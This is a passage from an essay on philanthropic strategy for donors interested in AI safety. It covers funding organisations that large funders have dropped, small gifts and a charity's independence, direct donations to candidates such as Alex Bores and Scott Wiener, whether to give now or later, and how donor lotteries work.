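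The evidence is better for gifts to organisations that large funders have dropped. Lightcone needed at least $1.4 million to stay open after Good Ventures stopped funding its field, and it raised slightly more than that, mainly from individuals. Those gifts did not replace a grant that Good Ventures would otherwise have made.

A refusal can also be a warning, so the reason for it matters. Dustin Moskovitz said he generally thought the areas Good Ventures left were valuable but didn't want responsibility for them. Somebody who gives $1,000 has no such public role to protect and can reasonably ignore that reason. But if several funders have refused a project because they think it will speed up dangerous research, the next person to consider it should worry that they are the one misjudging it. Applicants don't always know why they were refused, and they have an incentive to say that the refusal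 had nothing to do with the project's merits.

A large funder's exit may not be permanent. Moskovitz later gave $10 million to MIRI and joined Lightcone Commons. A donor who chooses an organisation because nobody else will fund it should check every year whether that is still true.

### Can $1,000 buy independence?

A charity with many donors can risk disappointing any one of them, but a single small gift hardly reduces a charity's dependence on a large funder. If an organisation with a $1 million budget gets $800,000 from one funder, another $1,000 from someone else lowers that funder's share from 80% to 79.9%. Lowering it to 50% would take $600,000, or 600 such gifts.

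Independence therefore depends on how many people give regularly and how varied they are. If most of the 600 work at the same few companies, or would all stop giving after the same controversy, the organisation has replaced dependence on one funder with dependence on one group. MIRI had a broad base of individual donors and kept to its own research agenda when Open Philanthropy's advisers preferred others. The donors may not be the reason, because MIRI also kept to it in the years when Open Philanthropy paid for more than half of its budget.

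### Gifts to candidates

Giving to a political candidate is the most distinctive thing an individual can do in the United States. Foundations cannot do it, and the law limits every individual to the same modest sum. The Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) lists a cap of $3,500 per person for each election. The primary and the general election count separately, so one person can give a candidate $7,000, as Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) explains.

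Jeff Kaufman, who works on early detection of pandemics, concluded in *Coming around to political donations* that political donations should become his main form of giving. Very little charitable money can legally go to candidates. Billionaires face the same cap as he does, and much of the money that Anthropic's staff are likely to give is in donor-advised funds, which can't support campaigns. His first gift to a campaign since college went to Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate who had worked on pandemic preparedness. Flynn lost, and Kaufman didn't think more money would have changed the result. He came to value signs that voters already liked a candidate, such as an earlier election win. He gave to several more candidates before reaching his conclusion.

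Despite the cap, large donors can give unlimited sums to super PACs, groups that advertise for or against candidates but may not coordinate with them. But direct gifts are more useful to a campaign, because the candidate can spend them on staff, events or whatever else the campaign needs. According to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, Anthropic employees had made 302 direct gifts worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026. Their favourite candidates were Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI transparency law, and Scott Wiener, who led the effort to pass California's.

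Company money is harder to use this way. One of Public First's backers, Anthropic, gave it $20 million, which many people expected to pay for election advertising. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed in April that Anthropic had forbidden that use in federal races.

Eric Neyman, who has helped to organise a group that ranks political giving opportunities, estimated in October 2025 that giving $85,000 to Alex Bores's campaign would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. By April, according to his *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, $3,500 bought only about five votes, compared with 12 in his first estimate, and raised the chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points. Each additional gift did less because Bores had raised more than Neyman expected and outside groups were spending far more. For a gift to be worthwhile,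 Bores's election had to be worth at least $8.5 million of other gifts on the first estimate and nearly $35 million on the second.

Bores lost the June primary by about four percentage points. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that super PACs spent over $19 million supporting him and more than $8 million opposing him, while AI company employees gave his campaign over $450,000 directly. At Neyman's rate of five votes for each $3,500, those direct gifts would have added about 640 votes, which is less than a four-point margin in any primary with more than 16,000 voters. A single backer could do far more through a super PAC. Chris Larsen, identified as an Anthropic investor in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026), funded a group that spent $3.3 million, equal to the maximum primary donation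 from about 940 people.

Wiener, by contrast, won Nancy Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco in November, although she had endorsed his opponent, according to the L.A. Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* leads with his AI legislation, but he was also a well-known state senator with a long record on housing. One win and one loss can't show whether direct gifts decide elections.

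Political gifts, unlike charitable ones, aren't tax-deductible, so for somebody whose deduction saves 30%, giving a candidate $3,500 costs as much as giving a charity $5,000. They also go on the public record, and Neyman warned in his appeal for Wiener, *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*, that this could affect donors' careers. People with more time than money might prefer to volunteer. Neyman guessed that canvassing strangers wins a vote every five to ten hours, and that volunteers might win one an hour by talking to voters they already know. At his estimate of $700 a vote, an hour with acquaintances would be worth more than most people could donate from an hour's pay.

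### Now or later?

Kaufman usually gives away half his income. In December 2025 he considered giving some of his savings too, because he expected Anthropic's staff to have much more to donate within a few years. In his hypothetical example, other people will give his favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000 to give. He can give it all now, so that the charity receives $1.2 million and then $10 million, or give half each year, so that it receives $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. The second $100,000 adds 9% to the charity's income if he gives it this year, but only 1% if he gives it next year.

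If each doubling of a charity's income does the same amount of good, that $100,000 achieves almost nine times as much this year as it would next year. Giving now can be better even if the new money is unlikely. If other people will give $1 million again next year without it, giving now is better as long as the chance of the $10 million is above about one in ten.

The calculation assumes that the charity can use the money now and that the new donors will like the same charity. Critics of AI companies may receive very little of the new money, so their supporters can't assume that a gift next year will achieve so much less than one now. The case for giving early is stronger for a research programme that Anthropic's staff already admire. Kaufman regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

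Coefficient Giving argues for giving now because organisations need time to hire and plan, though it admits that nobody knows how much new money will come or when. This argument supports a large two-year grant better than a single gift of $1,000, which isn't enough to let anybody offer a job. Many small donors who promise to give every month could have a similar effect to a large grant, because the organisation could budget for their money. Coefficient Giving's expansion also weakens Kaufman's argument as it applies to its grantees, because an organisation whose grant has just tripled is no longer in the lean year he had in mind.

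The first reason to wait is that such forecasts often fail. Readers reminded Kaufman that young companies often collapse, and that the movement had counted too heavily on FTX. Newly rich people also tend to keep more than they once intended. A donor who waits will learn which of these happened, whether the organisations that received huge grants in 2026 used them well, and which useful work the new donors left out. The needs may also be larger later if researchers find a method that works but takes a great deal of computing power to apply.

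Suppose a donor invests $1,000 at 7% a year for three years, and thinks each year brings a 20% chance that AI has advanced too far for the gift to help. The money grows to $1,225 but has only a 51% chance of still being useful, so it is worth about $627 in expectation. Waiting makes sense only if three years of learning would help the donor choose an organisation at least 1.6 times as good. A donor who thinks the yearly risk is 2% should wait even if they expect to learn nothing, because the money would be worth about $1,153 in expectation. People who disagree about when to give often disagree mainly about how soon transformative AI will arrive.

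A donor who waits can put the money in a donor-advised fund. They can then no longer spend it on themselves, but they can still put off choosing a recipient forever.

### For donors with little time

Investigating charities can cost more than a small gift is worth. Somebody who values their time at $50 an hour and spends 20 hours choosing where to send $1,000 doubles the cost of the gift. For this reason, Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* often recommends expert-run funds or a trusted evaluator's advice.

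An evaluator's list takes an evening to read and leaves the final choice with the donor. Donors should check the list's date, since Zvi Mowshowitz did not update his guide in 2026, and whether they agree with the evaluator about what matters. A pooled fund takes even less time. The Transformative AI Fund, successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, can combine thousands of small gifts into a researcher's salary, which none of its donors could pay alone. But displacement can also happen with a pooled fund, if a large funder tops it up or its managers choose projects that somebody else was about to support.

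A donor lottery is another way to deal with the work of researching charities. Donors pool their money, and one of them wins the right to say which charities should receive all of it. Shulman proposed a simple version in *Creating donor advised fund lottery* (2016), in which a nonprofit would collect gifts during the year, hold them in a donor-advised fund and use a public source of random numbers to choose the winner.

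In a donor lottery, each person's chance of directing the whole pot is proportional to their gift. In Giving What We Can's version, $2,000 bought a 2% chance of directing $100,000. If Alice gives $20,000, Bob $10,000 and Carol $30,000 to a pot of that size, their chances are 20%, 10% and 30%. A wealthy guarantor promises to make up the missing $40,000 and takes the remaining 40% chance. The organisers assign each person a range of numbers in advance. A random number published by an American government institute at a set time decides the winner, so anyone can check the result.

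In a donor lottery, each donor directs, on average, exactly as much money as they put in, but only the winner has to research where to give. An anonymous donor won the lottery that Giving What We Can drew in January 2025, in which 21 donors gave $108,577.65 between them for a $200,000 pot (Baka, Kuhn and Buonanno, 2024, *The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open*). The average gift was about $5,170, which bought a 2.6% chance of winning. If a winner would spend 40 hours on the decision, a typical entrant could expect to spend about one. If that research led to a choice 50% better, the average gift would be worth about $7,755 in expectation, before counting anybody's time.

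A commenter on *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* objected that the winner might choose worse than the entrants would have separately. One person will probably support fewer organisations, and may never hear of a project that another entrant knew about. The winner can reduce this problem by asking the other entrants for suggestions, or can pass the whole pot to a fund if their own research turns up nothing better.

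Giving What We Can says past lottery pots reached $2 million, but in December 2025 Lorenzo Buonanno confirmed that the organisation would not run another lottery. He suggested that donors who still wanted one could organise it themselves, as the first group had. They would need a charity willing to hold the money and, unless they filled the pot themselves, someone rich enough to guarantee the rest.
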